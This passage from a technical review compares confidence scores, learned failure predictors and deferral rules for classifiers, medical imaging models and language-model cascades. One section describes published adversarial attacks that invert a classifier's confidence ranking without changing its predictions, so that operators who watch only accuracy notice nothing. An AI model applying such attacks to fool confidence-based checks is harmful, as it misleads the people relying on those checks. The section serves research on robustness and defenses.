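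Pugnana and colleagues ranked the methods and used the Friedman and Nemenyi tests to find which differences were significant. The Friedman test checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance, and the Nemenyi test gives the gap that two average ranks must exceed to count as different. The ensemble that used averaged softmax response as its confidence score always came first, but 8 to 14 methods were statistically tied at the top, depending on the coverage and the type of task.

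Nine methods fell significantly behind the leaders at least once, including ConfidNet, SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers, REG and SELE. Self-Adaptive Training was the only learned score that never fell significantly behind. Plain softmax response never did either, nor did SelectiveNet's network when softmax response replaced its selection head.

A tie in this test is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. With 18 methods and 20 datasets, each counted once, average ranks must differ by almost six places to be significantly different. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that no single method wins and that the best one depends on what the user wants. Their results still give some guidance on whether to train an extra module, because no method significantly beat plain softmax response at any coverage.

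### Coverage, classes and noise

Methods often missed their target coverage, though seldom by much. On two-class tasks, counting any shortfall as a miss, they reached the target between 40% of the time (ConfidNet) and 57% of the time. Small misses are expected when a threshold is set on a finite sample. With 1,000 held-out examples and a 90% target, coverage on new data varies by about one percentage point from sample to sample. On tasks with more classes, only ConfidNet and softmax response applied to SelectiveNet's network ever fell short by more than five points.

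The uneven treatment of classes is more serious. On seven two-class datasets where the rarer class makes up at most a quarter of cases, most methods rejected that class far more often than the other. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of SelectiveNet's accepted cases was 0.375 times its share of all cases, so SelectiveNet rejected about 74% of the rarer class but only 30% of cases overall. Eleven of the 18 methods rejected more than 65% of the rarer class. Pugnana and colleagues warn that if the rarer class is bad loan applicants, staff may come to treat a rejection by the model as a sign of a bad applicant.

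Two post-hoc rules, PLUGINAUC and AUCROSS, avoided this. They reject cases where the rarer class's probability lies between two bounds, chosen so that abstaining doesn't harm the classifier's ability to tell the classes apart. This can reduce accuracy, since PLUGINAUC is one of the nine methods that did significantly worse on errors.

To meet target error rates, Pugnana and colleagues used Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm, allowing a 0.1% chance of failure. At the strictest target, the ensemble with averaged softmax response covered 48% of examples, with an error rate about a third of the target. REG covered about 16%, and its error rate averaged three times the target. A valid guarantee should almost never fail like this, whatever the quality of the score. One possible reason is that the study also used the calibration data to tune each method, which the guarantee doesn't allow for.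 Another is that the error rate can be erratic when a method accepts very few test examples.

The ideal coverage on random noise is zero, but no method achieved this on every image dataset. Most methods rejected nearly all the noise when trained on SVHN at the lower target coverages. When trained on TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, all but REG and the ensemble scored by entropy accepted nearly all of it. That ensemble also had the lowest average coverage on noise, at 22%, but it was significantly worse than the best methods on ordinary errors at least once. REG, despite its success on TissueMNIST noise, was among the worst methods at ranking ordinary errors.

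The benchmark was broad, but Pugnana and colleagues trained each method only once per dataset. Their 100 resamples of each test set therefore don't measure how much the ranking of methods would change if they were retrained. They also used only neural networks, although tree-based models usually do better on tabular data.

### Nine scores on medical images

ConfidNet's clearest success in FD-Shifts was on medical images, the tissue patches of CAMELYON. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, also from 2022, compares nine scores on six other medical datasets. Of the nine scores, only ConfidNet is a learned failure predictor.

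Five of the other eight scores are familiar: softmax response, DOCTOR, Trust Score, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. The sixth, the Laplace approximation, fits a range of plausible last-layer weights around the trained ones. The last two, SWAG and DUQ, need a specially trained classifier. SWAG averages over weights collected during training, and DUQ measures the distance to class centers.

The table shows how well the underlying classifiers did, as accuracy for the first four tasks and as AUROC for the two-class tasks.

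| Dataset | Task | Single network | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | 11 organs in CT scans | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| PathMNIST | 9 classes of colon tissue | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| TissueMNIST | 8 types of kidney cell | 66.3% | 68.2% |
| BUSI | normal, benign or malignant breast ultrasound | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| RSNA | pneumonia in chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.877 |
| EyePACS | sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy | 0.899 | 0.918 |

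Failure AUROC exceeded 0.75 on every dataset, so the scores detected errors much better than chance, but none consistently beat softmax response. None did so on the study's second metric either, which is the share of errors a system misses when it rejects 20% of its correct predictions. This share remained very high on most datasets. Ensembles made fewer errors on all six tasks, but they were not consistently better at distinguishing their errors from their correct predictions.

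Trust Score did well on some datasets but clearly worse than softmax response on TissueMNIST and RSNA. The classes in those two datasets also overlapped more in the network's features, which makes Trust Score's ratio of distances less informative.

Bernhardt and colleagues trained every network with dropout, whether or not the score used it at test time. This avoids the mismatch between classifiers that made ConfidNet look worse in FD-Shifts. But the comparison has another weakness, because they did not fine-tune the main network while training ConfidNet and so apparently left out the duplicate encoder, which had supplied all of ConfidNet's gain on CIFAR-100. They repeated the benchmark with two other architectures and found the same pattern, but omitted ConfidNet from those runs because it required too much computation.

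Results on BUSI, the smallest dataset, are weak evidence either way. BUSI has only 780 images, 156 of them for testing, and the classifier gets about 41 of those 156 wrong. With so few errors, chance alone can move failure AUROC by around 0.05.

### Medical studies from 2026

Later work mostly supports the view that the classifier's own confidence is hard to beat. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* reports strong results for softmax response with a newer architecture. On images of organs, withholding the least confident half of the predictions cut the error rate from 10.3% to below 1%. But on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs, failure AUROC was only 0.714, about the same as for a ResNet-18. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark of medical images under distribution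 shift in which no score was consistently best.

In *Multimodal behavioral phenotyping for depressive-spectrum classification and severity estimation*, a study of patients, a model trained to predict the classifier's mistakes reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.83 in two settings. Its inputs included which kinds of data were missing for each patient, but the most important were the classifier's own entropy and calibrated confidence. Most of the model's ability to predict mistakes may therefore have been available without training it.

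Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, directly tested adding outside evidence. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and applied them to patients at Stanford and in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, was present. When a network decided that a finding was present, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time.

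The post-hoc score was the decision margin, the distance between a finding's logit and the threshold for reporting it. For any one finding, this ranks the positive decisions in the same order as the network's probability does. The alternative used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, on the theory that a network is more likely to be wrong when it relies on other areas.

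The margin was the best single score for positive decisions in five of six combinations of network and hospital, with a failure AUROC between 0.646 and 0.685. At NIH, the saliency measure was close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.484 and 0.524.

They then fitted a very small learned failure predictor, a logistic regression trained on NIH data to predict errors from the margin and from how stable the decision was under small changes to the image, with and without the saliency measure. Adding saliency changed failure AUROC for the DenseNet's positive decisions by +0.002 at NIH and −0.023 in Hanoi. At NIH, after adjusting for the other inputs, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors, so the regression gave concentration a negative weight. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, so the weight learned at NIH had the wrong sign.

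Refitting with labels from the new hospital corrected the sign but gave no significant gain for positive decisions. It did help detect missed findings, raising failure AUROC at Stanford by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer. A learned predictor can therefore help at a new site if enough local cases are labeled to fit it there.

The diagnostic thresholds also transferred poorly. On Stanford data, the DenseNet still ranked X-rays for edema with an AUROC above 0.82, but it detected only 0.8% of cases at the NIH threshold, down from 42.4%. Testing on data from the original source also gives little guidance on which network to choose. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 switched rank at detecting collapsed lungs when the data came from another source.

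### Attacks that leave the prediction alone

All of these tests assume that nobody is trying to fool the confidence score. An adversarial attack changes an image, usually too slightly for a person to notice, and most often aims to make the classifier choose the wrong class. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that keeps every predicted class the same. It moves correctly classified images towards the boundary between classes and misclassified images away from it, so the errors move to the top of the confidence ranking. Because accuracy stays constant, an operator who monitors only accuracy sees nothing wrong.

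The attacker needs to know which predictions are correct, which limits large-scale use, though another accurate model can provide a good guess. Some attackers would not need this information, such as someone who wants a lender to be confident in all its approvals, including the bad ones.

With full access to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the strongest version raised the AURC of softmax response about eightfold, from 0.07 to 0.56. The network's error rate $e$ is 24%, so a random score would have an AURC of 0.24. If every error ranked above every correct prediction, AURC would be

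$$e + e \ln\frac{1}{e} \approx 0.58.$$

The attack therefore almost completely reversed the ranking given by softmax response, rather than just making it uninformative. Attackers without access to the network's internals can prepare the changes on other networks, and this still made AURC 3.5 to 6.5 times worse across five architectures.

Ensembles were more robust than single networks to weak attacks. An attack that nearly quadrupled the AURC of a single ResNet-50 only doubled that of an ensemble of ten. Against the strongest attack, the ensemble's AURC also rose about eightfold. Monte Carlo dropout was somewhat more robust than softmax response when the attacker lacked access to the network, but gave little protection otherwise.

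SelectiveNet's selection head fared no better when Galil and El-Yaniv tested it on CIFAR-10 with two different networks. For a ResNet-18 at about 65% coverage, the attack raised selective risk from 0.12% to 8.0%. The network misclassifies 5.2% of all images, so the highest possible risk at this coverage is about 8.0%, which means the head accepted practically every error. Accepting every image would have given a lower risk of 5.2%. The attack raised AURC by about the same proportion as it did for softmax response on ordinary networks of the same two architectures.

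The most harmful version of the attack targeted softmax response, even though the system was using the selection head to abstain. The two outputs share their features, so a change to the input that distorts one also distorts the other. A small head is therefore unlikely to offer protection merely because an attacker doesn't know about it. Galil and El-Yaniv did not attack ConfidNet. Its duplicate encoder computes its own features, which might offer some protection, but their attacks also transferred between entirely separate networks.

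### Later attacks and defenses

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) found the same vulnerability in newer classifiers. Their strongest attack raises confidence in wrong predictions and lowers it in correct ones. On CIFAR-100, it increased expected calibration error from 5% to 61% for a ResNet-50 and from 6% to 62% for a vision transformer. Larger networks were not clearly safer. An attack that only lowers confidence, prepared on the transformer, also tripled the calibration error of an ensemble of both networks.

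These attacks are harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, one standard detector separated ordinary adversarial images from clean ones almost perfectly, but its AUROC fell to about 72% for the confidence attack. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also notes that confidence attacks evade detection because the labels do not change.

Calibration error does not fully measure the harm to abstention, which depends on how inputs are ranked by confidence. The most effective defense that Obadinma and colleagues tested raises low confidences into a narrower, higher range. If the inputs stay in the same order, this defense does not help a system that abstains.

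Another defense is adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the classifier's training data. Galil and El-Yaniv saw no significant benefit from it, though their figures are slightly more encouraging for weaker attacks. When the attacker had full access to the model, a moderate-strength attack raised AURC to 0.29 for an ordinary EfficientNet but only to 0.14 for an adversarially trained one. The two models did equally badly against the strongest attack.

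*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared several forms of adversarial training on classifiers that abstain. Its attacks do change the predicted class, so they test a different threat. Networks that kept more predictions correct under attack were not reliably better at giving their errors lower confidence than their correct predictions. With three strong existing methods, a system limited to a 5% error rate could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

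Their own method, EV-AT, trains the classifier to output a distribution over possible class probabilities and penalizes changes in that distribution when an attacker alters the image. The confidence score still comes from the classifier's output, with no extra module. In one setting, EV-AT was slightly less accurate under attack than the most accurate rival (55.4% against 56.2%) but had a better AUGRC (0.107 against 0.113), so it must have ranked its errors better. These experiments did not test whether EV-AT would also resist an attack that leaves the predicted class unchanged.

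Learned rules for passing inputs to someone else have the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) presents two attacks on such rules and a training method that resists them.

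## Passing hard inputs to a second model: when a learned deferral rule wins

Softmax response is hard to beat when every abstention carries the same penalty. But if a second model takes over the rejected inputs, deferring an input helps only if the second model does better on it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in cascades, where a model that needs little compute answers the inputs it can handle and passes the rest to one that needs more. The paper identifies three situations in which a threshold on softmax response defers the wrong inputs and a small trained network does better, though on ordinary data the network gained almost nothing.

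### When deferring pays

Let $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_2(x)$ be the true probabilities that the cheap and the expensive model are right about input $x$. Let $c$ be the cost of calling the expensive model, measured in errors, so that at $c = 0.05$ twenty calls cost as much as one mistake. If the cheap model answers, the expected loss is $1-\eta_1(x)$. If the system defers, the expected loss is $1-\eta_2(x)+c$. Deferring is therefore better exactly when

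$$\eta_2(x)-\eta_1(x) > c.$$

Jitkrittum and colleagues derive this from the risk of the whole system. Let $r(x)$ be 1 for deferred inputs and 0 for the others. The risk is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-\eta_1(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x)\,\bigl(\eta_1(x)-\eta_2(x)+c\bigr)\bigr].$$

The deferral rule can't change the first term, which is the first model's error rate. The second term is smallest when the system defers every input for which the inner bracket is negative. A wrong decision on an input adds the bracket's absolute value to the expected loss on that input, so it does little harm when the gain from deferring is close to $c$. If the system may defer only a fixed share of inputs, the same rule applies, with $c$ set to produce that share.

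A threshold on the first model's confidence uses only $\eta_1$, and the confidence matches $\eta_1$ only if the model's probabilities are right. The threshold still gives the best possible accuracy at every deferral rate if ranking inputs by $\eta_1$ produces the same order as ranking them by $\eta_1-\eta_2$. The simplest case is a second model that is equally reliable on all inputs. If it is always right, the deferral rule reduces to Chow's rule. The second model's reliability may also vary, as long as the two orders still match. For example, if it corrects half of the first model's errors on every kind of input and adds none, the gain from deferring is $(1-\eta_1)/2$, which is largest where confidence is lowest.

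The orders can also disagree completely:

| Input | Cheap model right | Expensive model right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.98 | +0.28 |

At a deferral cost of 0.05, the optimal rule defers only B. A confidence threshold can't do this, because any threshold high enough to defer B also defers A. Expected accuracy on the two inputs is 55% without deferral, 40% when deferring only A, and 54% when deferring both, so no confidence threshold does better than never deferring. Deferring only B gives 69%.

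The confidence threshold lacks information about the second model. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the first model's confidences in this example are already exact. A learned deferral rule can use information about the second model, which is a different advantage from the one in Gollakota and colleagues' theorem, which concerns how well a module can predict the loss of a single classifier.

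### A small network that estimates the gain

Computing the gain directly would mean running the second model on every input, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead train a small network to predict the gain from the first model's probabilities. Its inputs are the entropy of those probabilities, the ten highest values and the identity of the predicted class. It has two hidden layers, with 64 and 16 units, and one output. Training takes a few minutes and doesn't need a GPU, but both models have to classify a held-out set of labelled images, 5,000 for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

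Jitkrittum and colleagues call this rule "post-hoc" because both classifiers are already trained. But the rule itself is learned, so it belongs with ConfidNet rather than with temperature scaling or the logit margin.

They tried three training targets:

- **Diff-01** is 1 if only the expensive model is right, −1 if only the cheap model is right, and 0 otherwise. Under squared error, the ideal output is exactly $\eta_2-\eta_1$.
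- **Diff-Prob** is the expensive model's true class probability minus the cheap model's. It applies ConfidNet's target to both models and takes the difference, with mean absolute error as the loss.
- **MaxProb** is the expensive model's softmax response. The system subtracts the cheap model's own softmax response from the prediction to estimate the gain.

MaxProb depends on the expensive model's confidence matching its chance of being correct. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that a network trained only on dog images could be very confident about other images, so they recommend targets that use the true label in such cases.

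The predicted class is an important input to the deferral network, which can learn that the second model is good at beagles and bad at teapots. Softmax response treats a 60% "beagle" and a 60% "teapot" alike.

### Dogs, noisy labels and rare classes

In the first situation, the second model is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues used MobileNet V2, trained on all of ImageNet, as the first model. The second, the larger EfficientNet B0, was trained on every image from the 119 dog classes but only a fraction of the images from other classes. As they cut that fraction to 4% and then 2%, the confidence-based rule kept deferring non-dog images, which the specialist was worse at classifying. The learned rules picked out the dogs and reached higher accuracy, especially when the system deferred few images. Dogs make up about 12% of the test images, so a system that defers more than that has to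 include images the specialist classifies badly.

Noisy labels can also make confidence a poor deferral rule. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the CIFAR-100 training images of 0, 10 or 25 classes, then trained a ResNet-8 and a larger ResNet-14 on the result. Neither model could learn the noisy classes. The ResNet-8 had low confidence on them, so the confidence rule deferred images that the ResNet-14 would also get wrong. The learned rules left images with extremely low confidence to the ResNet-8 and deferred others instead, which raised accuracy over a wide range of deferral rates. Diff-01 also clearly beat confidence on Mini-ImageNet with real label errors at a noise rate of 60%.

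Distribution shift can affect the two models differently. One experiment tested this by keeping all 500 training images for each of 100, 50 or 25 classes of CIFAR-100 and only 50 images for each remaining class. The test set had the same number of images from every class. A ResNet-56 handled the rare classes better than a ResNet-8, and Diff-01 learned to send images from those classes to the ResNet-56.

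Each series also included an ordinary version, in which the second model was a generalist, no classes were noisy, or all classes were the same size. The learned rules had little or no advantage in these versions. They also didn't help much on MNIST, where the first model had only two hidden units and the second, a ResNet-56, made almost no errors.

Jitkrittum and colleagues give two reasons why a learned deferral rule may not improve on the confidence rule. If the second model's probabilities equal the true ones, predicting its confidence means estimating the same probabilities that the first model is already trained to estimate. And if the second model's errors can't be predicted from the first model's outputs, the best prediction of its reliability is a constant, so the learned rule reduces to the confidence rule.

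### Overfitting with 64 and 16 hidden units

The learned rule can also make deferral worse. When the specialist was trained on all the dog images and 8% of the others, the difference between the two models became harder to predict. A Diff-01 network fitted its training images well but failed to generalize to the test set.

On ImageNet, the network has 1,011 inputs because each possible predicted class has its own, so it must fit about 66,000 weights with 10,000 images. Each predicted class has 64 weights of its own and, on average, ten images to set them. Useful examples are also scarce, much as errors are for a failure predictor, because the Diff-01 target is 0 whenever both models are right or both are wrong. Only the images on which one model succeeds and the other fails show which model to prefer.

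Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, ran variants of the three tests on CIFAR-100 and medical images. All methods performed similarly on clean data. With a specialist on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, confidence did extremely badly, while Diff-01 did well but varied more between runs. Diff-01 failed on the specialist version of PathMNIST, which Soen and colleagues suggest was due to overfitting.

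Their own learned rule was more robust, and usually came first or second on the corrupted datasets. It trains a scorer to choose between keeping and deferring an input. Each held-out example counts more towards "keep" if the cheap model does well on it, and more towards "defer" if the expensive model does. In one limiting case, the rule thresholds the relative gain, $(\eta_2-\eta_1)/(\eta_1+\eta_2)$, which doesn't rank inputs optimally. An input with $\eta_1=0.1$ and $\eta_2=0.3$ scores 0.50, and one with $\eta_1=0.5$ and $\eta_2=0.9$ scores 0.29, although deferring the second gains twice as much. So the method's robustness probably comes from a target that is easier to learn, as Corbière and colleagues argued for the true class probability.

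Soen and colleagues trained the deferral rule on clean held-out data even when the classifiers had trained on corrupted data. The learned rule therefore had labels from the test conditions, which the confidence rule never used. Using those labels to correct the first model's probabilities might remove some of the learned rule's advantage, but no such correction could identify which inputs a specialist model handles well.

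### Confidence in a whole sentence

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a softmax over its vocabulary at each step. A cascade of language models therefore has to combine many probabilities into one confidence score. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Model Cascades* that the obvious ways of doing this depend too much on the length of the output.

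The probability of the whole output is the product of its token probabilities. Five tokens at 0.90 each give 0.59, and fifty tokens at 0.98 each give 0.36, so using this score tends to defer long answers. Averaging the log-probabilities reverses the order of these two outputs and tends to defer short answers. Averaging can also hide one doubtful token among many easy ones. Nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.20 have a geometric mean of 0.91, although the token at 0.20 may be the name or date that answers the question.

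Gupta and colleagues tried quantiles of the token probabilities instead. The minimum helped identify translations with unknown symbols and repeated phrases, and the 0.8 quantile tended to identify short, uncertain outputs. No single quantile worked on every task, so they trained a small network on several quantiles plus the sum and the average. For tasks with a right answer, the network's target was 1 if the large model was right and the small one wrong, and 0 otherwise. Unlike Diff-01, this target doesn't count cases where deferring would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

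The experiments used FLAN-T5 Base and the larger FLAN-T5 Large, both small by today's standards. The table shows the percentage change in the area under the curve of quality against deferral rate, compared with deferring at random. In the last column, the learned rule also uses embeddings (internal feature vectors) from both models.

| Task | Sum | Average | Minimum | Learned | Learned, with embeddings |
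|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +10.4 | +12.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +15.5 | +19.6 |
| German to French translation | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +3.6 | +3.7 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 | +5.9 |
| TyDiQA, Swahili questions | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | +5.2 | +5.0 |

On MNLI and TriviaQA, summing the log-probabilities was worse than deferring at random. The learned rule had its largest successes on the same two tasks, but the absolute gain was smaller on TriviaQA, where the area rose only from about 0.084 to 0.097. Over all 17 tasks, the learned rule without embeddings beat the plain sum on nine, tied on two and lost on six.

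The embeddings helped most on classification tasks, but they require extra computation. One comes from the large model's first decoder layer, which reads the output of that model's encoder, so the system must run the encoder before deciding whether to call the model. The deferral rate doesn't include this computation.

### Newer language models at equal budgets

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, made a more demanding comparison using eight language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and five benchmarks. For each budget, he chose the models and thresholds using half the questions and measured accuracy on the other half. The table gives the average improvement, in percentage points, over the best single model within the same budget.

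The untrained score is the average negative entropy over the answer's tokens. The learned scores are linear models whose inputs are either summaries of the token probabilities or embeddings of the prompt and answer. Some predict whether the current model is right, and the others predict the Diff-01 target.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Token probabilities, correctness | Token probabilities, Diff-01 | Embeddings, correctness | Embeddings, Diff-01 |
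|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.44 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.01 | 5.98 | 6.48 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

The untrained score gained an average of 5.54 points across the five benchmarks, and the two Diff-01 scores gained 5.56 and 5.58. Training therefore added almost nothing on average, though it changed the gains on individual benchmarks. The embedding score with the Diff-01 target was the best of all the scores on TriviaQA, MATH and LiveCodeBench, and the worst on MMLU.

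The choice of training target mattered more than the decision to train. With embeddings as input, switching the target from the current model's correctness to Diff-01 raised the average gain from 4.11 to 5.58 points. Bouchard's analysis ignores the resources needed to produce each score, which slightly favors the embedding scores.

He also derived how much a confidence score can gain. For two models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the accuracy advantage over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates, is

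$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac12\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

$A_1$ is the failure AUROC of the cheap model's score. $A_2$ measures how well the same score predicts whether the expensive model is right. Suppose the cheap model is 60% accurate, the expensive model is 80% accurate, and $A_1$ is 0.8. If the score contains no information about the expensive model's errors, $A_2$ is 0.5 and the average advantage is 7.2 points. If it predicts both models' errors equally well, $A_2$ is 0.8 and the advantage is 2.4 points.

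A high failure AUROC therefore does not guarantee a good cascade. A score that mainly measures how hard a question is will defer many questions that both models get wrong, much as confidence did with the noisy classes of CIFAR-100. Bouchard confirmed this with simulated scores whose failure AUROC stayed at 0.9. As these scores depended more on difficulty shared by all the models, their advantage over random deferral fell from 4.5 to 1.4 points on MMLU and from 3.9 to −1.1 on MATH.

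For longer cascades, the optimal rule is to choose the model with the lowest sum of error probability and cost. The last stage can also be a person, as in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, where a human expert takes over when both language models abstain. But in Bouchard's tests, allowing more than two language models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons.

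### Paying for the confidence score

A cascade runs the cheap model on every input, so it can cost more than always calling the expensive model. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (2026) works out when this happens. If the cheap model costs $c_L$ per query, the expensive model costs $c_D$, and the system defers a share $e$ of the queries, the average cost per query is $c_L + e\,c_D$. This is less than $c_D$ only if $e < 1 - c_L/c_D$. For some pairs of models and scores, no threshold meets both a cost target and a quality target.

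*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives an example where the confidence score took too much computation. The experiment used Gemma-3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters on 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The score, a version of semantic entropy, measures how much ten sampled answers from the small model differ in meaning. It predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but predicted whether deferring would turn a wrong answer into a right one with an AUROC of only 0.734. Both models failed on 43% of the problems, and the small model's answers to those also differed in meaning.

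Deferring 56% of the problems gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone, because the small model solved some problems that the large one didn't. But if a small-model answer costs one unit and a large-model answer costs 12, the cascade costs 16.7 units per problem, more than the large model alone. Reducing the samples to five and adding token probabilities lowered the cost to 9.8 units, 18% less than the large model alone. This version deferred 40% of the problems and reached 50.8% accuracy, about six more correct answers out of 250 than the large model alone.

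Asking a model to state its confidence is another option. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models graded students' work and passed uncertain decisions to larger models from the same family. This reduced costs by 76% with Claude models, 49% with GPT models and 81% with Gemini models, compared with always using the larger model. The Gemini cascade saved the most money but agreed measurably less well with human graders than the larger model alone, because the small model's stated confidence was a poor predictor of its errors. The confidence thresholds came from the evaluation data, so savings might be smaller on a new set of student work.

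Pishehvar and colleagues also report a learned probe, a small model that reads a language model's hidden states and predicts whether deferring will help. On synthetic arithmetic, it made this prediction with an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.733 for semantic entropy. However, the test set had only 26 questions, so the rise in accuracy from 57.7% to 61.5% was one more correct answer. On a similar arithmetic set, a rule that only counted digits and operations predicted the small model's errors about as well as semantic entropy did. The probe may therefore have learned little more than how long each problem was.

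### Routers that choose before any model answers

A router picks a model from the question alone. This avoids running the cheap model on deferred questions, but the saving is small when the cheap model costs much less than the expensive one. If the expensive model costs twelve times as much and receives 40% of the questions, a cascade with a free confidence score costs 5.8 units per question and a router costs 5.4. However, the router can't use any information from the cheap model's answer when deciding whether to defer.

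The best-known learned router is RouteLLM, which is trained on human preference data. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) calls it the strongest published evidence that a learned router can keep quality high while using the strong model much less often. Its most expensive version adds at most about 0.4% to the cost of a GPT-4 answer. But RouteLLM doesn't test whether a cascade would have done better on the same questions, and its quality target is an average over all traffic, so it can meet the target while serving a minority of users badly.

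Simpler methods may work as well. *Optimising Calls to Large Language Models with Uncertainty-Based Two-Tier Selection* (2024) proposes using the small model's uncertainty instead of the extra neural model that most cascades and routers rely on. In *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, Li (2025) found that a well-tuned nearest-neighbour lookup, which checks how each model did on similar past questions, matched and often beat more complex learned routers.

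A lookup works only if questions that look alike are similarly difficult. Pishehvar and colleagues tried one on GSM8K with 150 stored problems, and it predicted whether deferring would help with an AUROC of 0.570, compared with 0.656 for semantic entropy. On synthetic arithmetic, where the wording reveals the difficulty, the lookup reached 0.700 and semantic entropy only 0.510.

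## Large pretrained models: learned correctness predictors against built-in probabilities

Most of the classifiers discussed so far had trained on labelled examples of their task, so their probabilities were already fitted to it. Large pretrained models often work without such training, so a failure predictor trained on labelled examples of the task has information the model never received. In the studies below, learned predictors usually beat the model's built-in probabilities on the kind of data they trained on, often by a wide margin, but they lose most of that lead on new tasks.

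### Classifying with CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions from the web. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. To sort photographs by dog breed, a user writes a short text for each breed, such as "a photo of a beagle". If $v$ is the image embedding and $t_k$ the text embedding of class $k$, the class probabilities are

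$$p_k = \frac{e^{\,v\cdot t_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,v\cdot t_j/\tau}}.$$

The highest of these is CLIP's softmax response. The temperature $\tau$ comes from pretraining, and nobody fits it to the user's classes.

In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) trained a failure predictor on these embeddings and left CLIP unchanged. In one of their examples, CLIP labels an American Eskimo dog a Siberian husky with high confidence. A predictor that receives only the image may miss this error, because the photograph is clear and the difficulty comes from the similarity between the two breeds.

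ViLU therefore takes three inputs:

- the image embedding $v$
- the text embedding of the predicted class
- a weighted average of the text embeddings of all candidate classes, with weights that depend on the image.

A cross-attention layer computes the weighted average. With trained matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and embeddings of length $d$, it is

$$\sum_k a_k W_V t_k, \qquad a = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(W_Q v)^\top (W_K t_k)}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

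where the softmax runs over the classes. This works for any number of classes, so the same module can handle a new list. A network with four layers turns the three vectors into a probability that the prediction is wrong. For the CLIP model in the main experiments, the whole module has roughly 1.7 million weights, about 1% as many as CLIP itself.

The training target is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. The loss is binary cross-entropy, with each error weighted by

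$$w = \log\left(1 + \frac{\text{correct predictions in the batch}}{\text{errors in the batch}}\right).$$

If CLIP gets 80% of a batch right, each error counts 1.6 times as much as a correct prediction. Full balancing would make each error count 4 times as much.

### ViLU against softmax response

Lafon and colleagues tested ViLU on 13 classification datasets and three collections of captioned images. In the caption tests, CLIP picked each image's caption out of a batch of 1,024, so the candidates changed from batch to batch. The table gives failure AUROC for some of the datasets. The ConfidNet-style module is trained with squared error to predict CLIP's loss from the image embedding alone, and it has no duplicate encoder.

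| Dataset | Softmax response | ConfidNet-style | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7% | 80.3% | 91.5% |
| Flowers102 | 86.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| Oxford Pets | 87.2% | 84.1% | 94.4% |
| ImageNet | 80.8% | 78.7% | 89.5% |
| CC12M captions | 88.8% | 74.4% | 95.2% |
| LAION-400M captions | 91.7% | 80.2% | 97.3% |

ViLU had the best result on all 16 datasets. Its gains were far larger than ConfidNet's in 2019, which were a point or less on most datasets. Tuning CLIP's temperature for calibration raised the average AUROC of softmax response only from 81.8% to 82.0%. Lafon and colleagues did not try the normalised maximum logit or tuning the temperature for AURC, methods that had helped some ImageNet classifiers much more.

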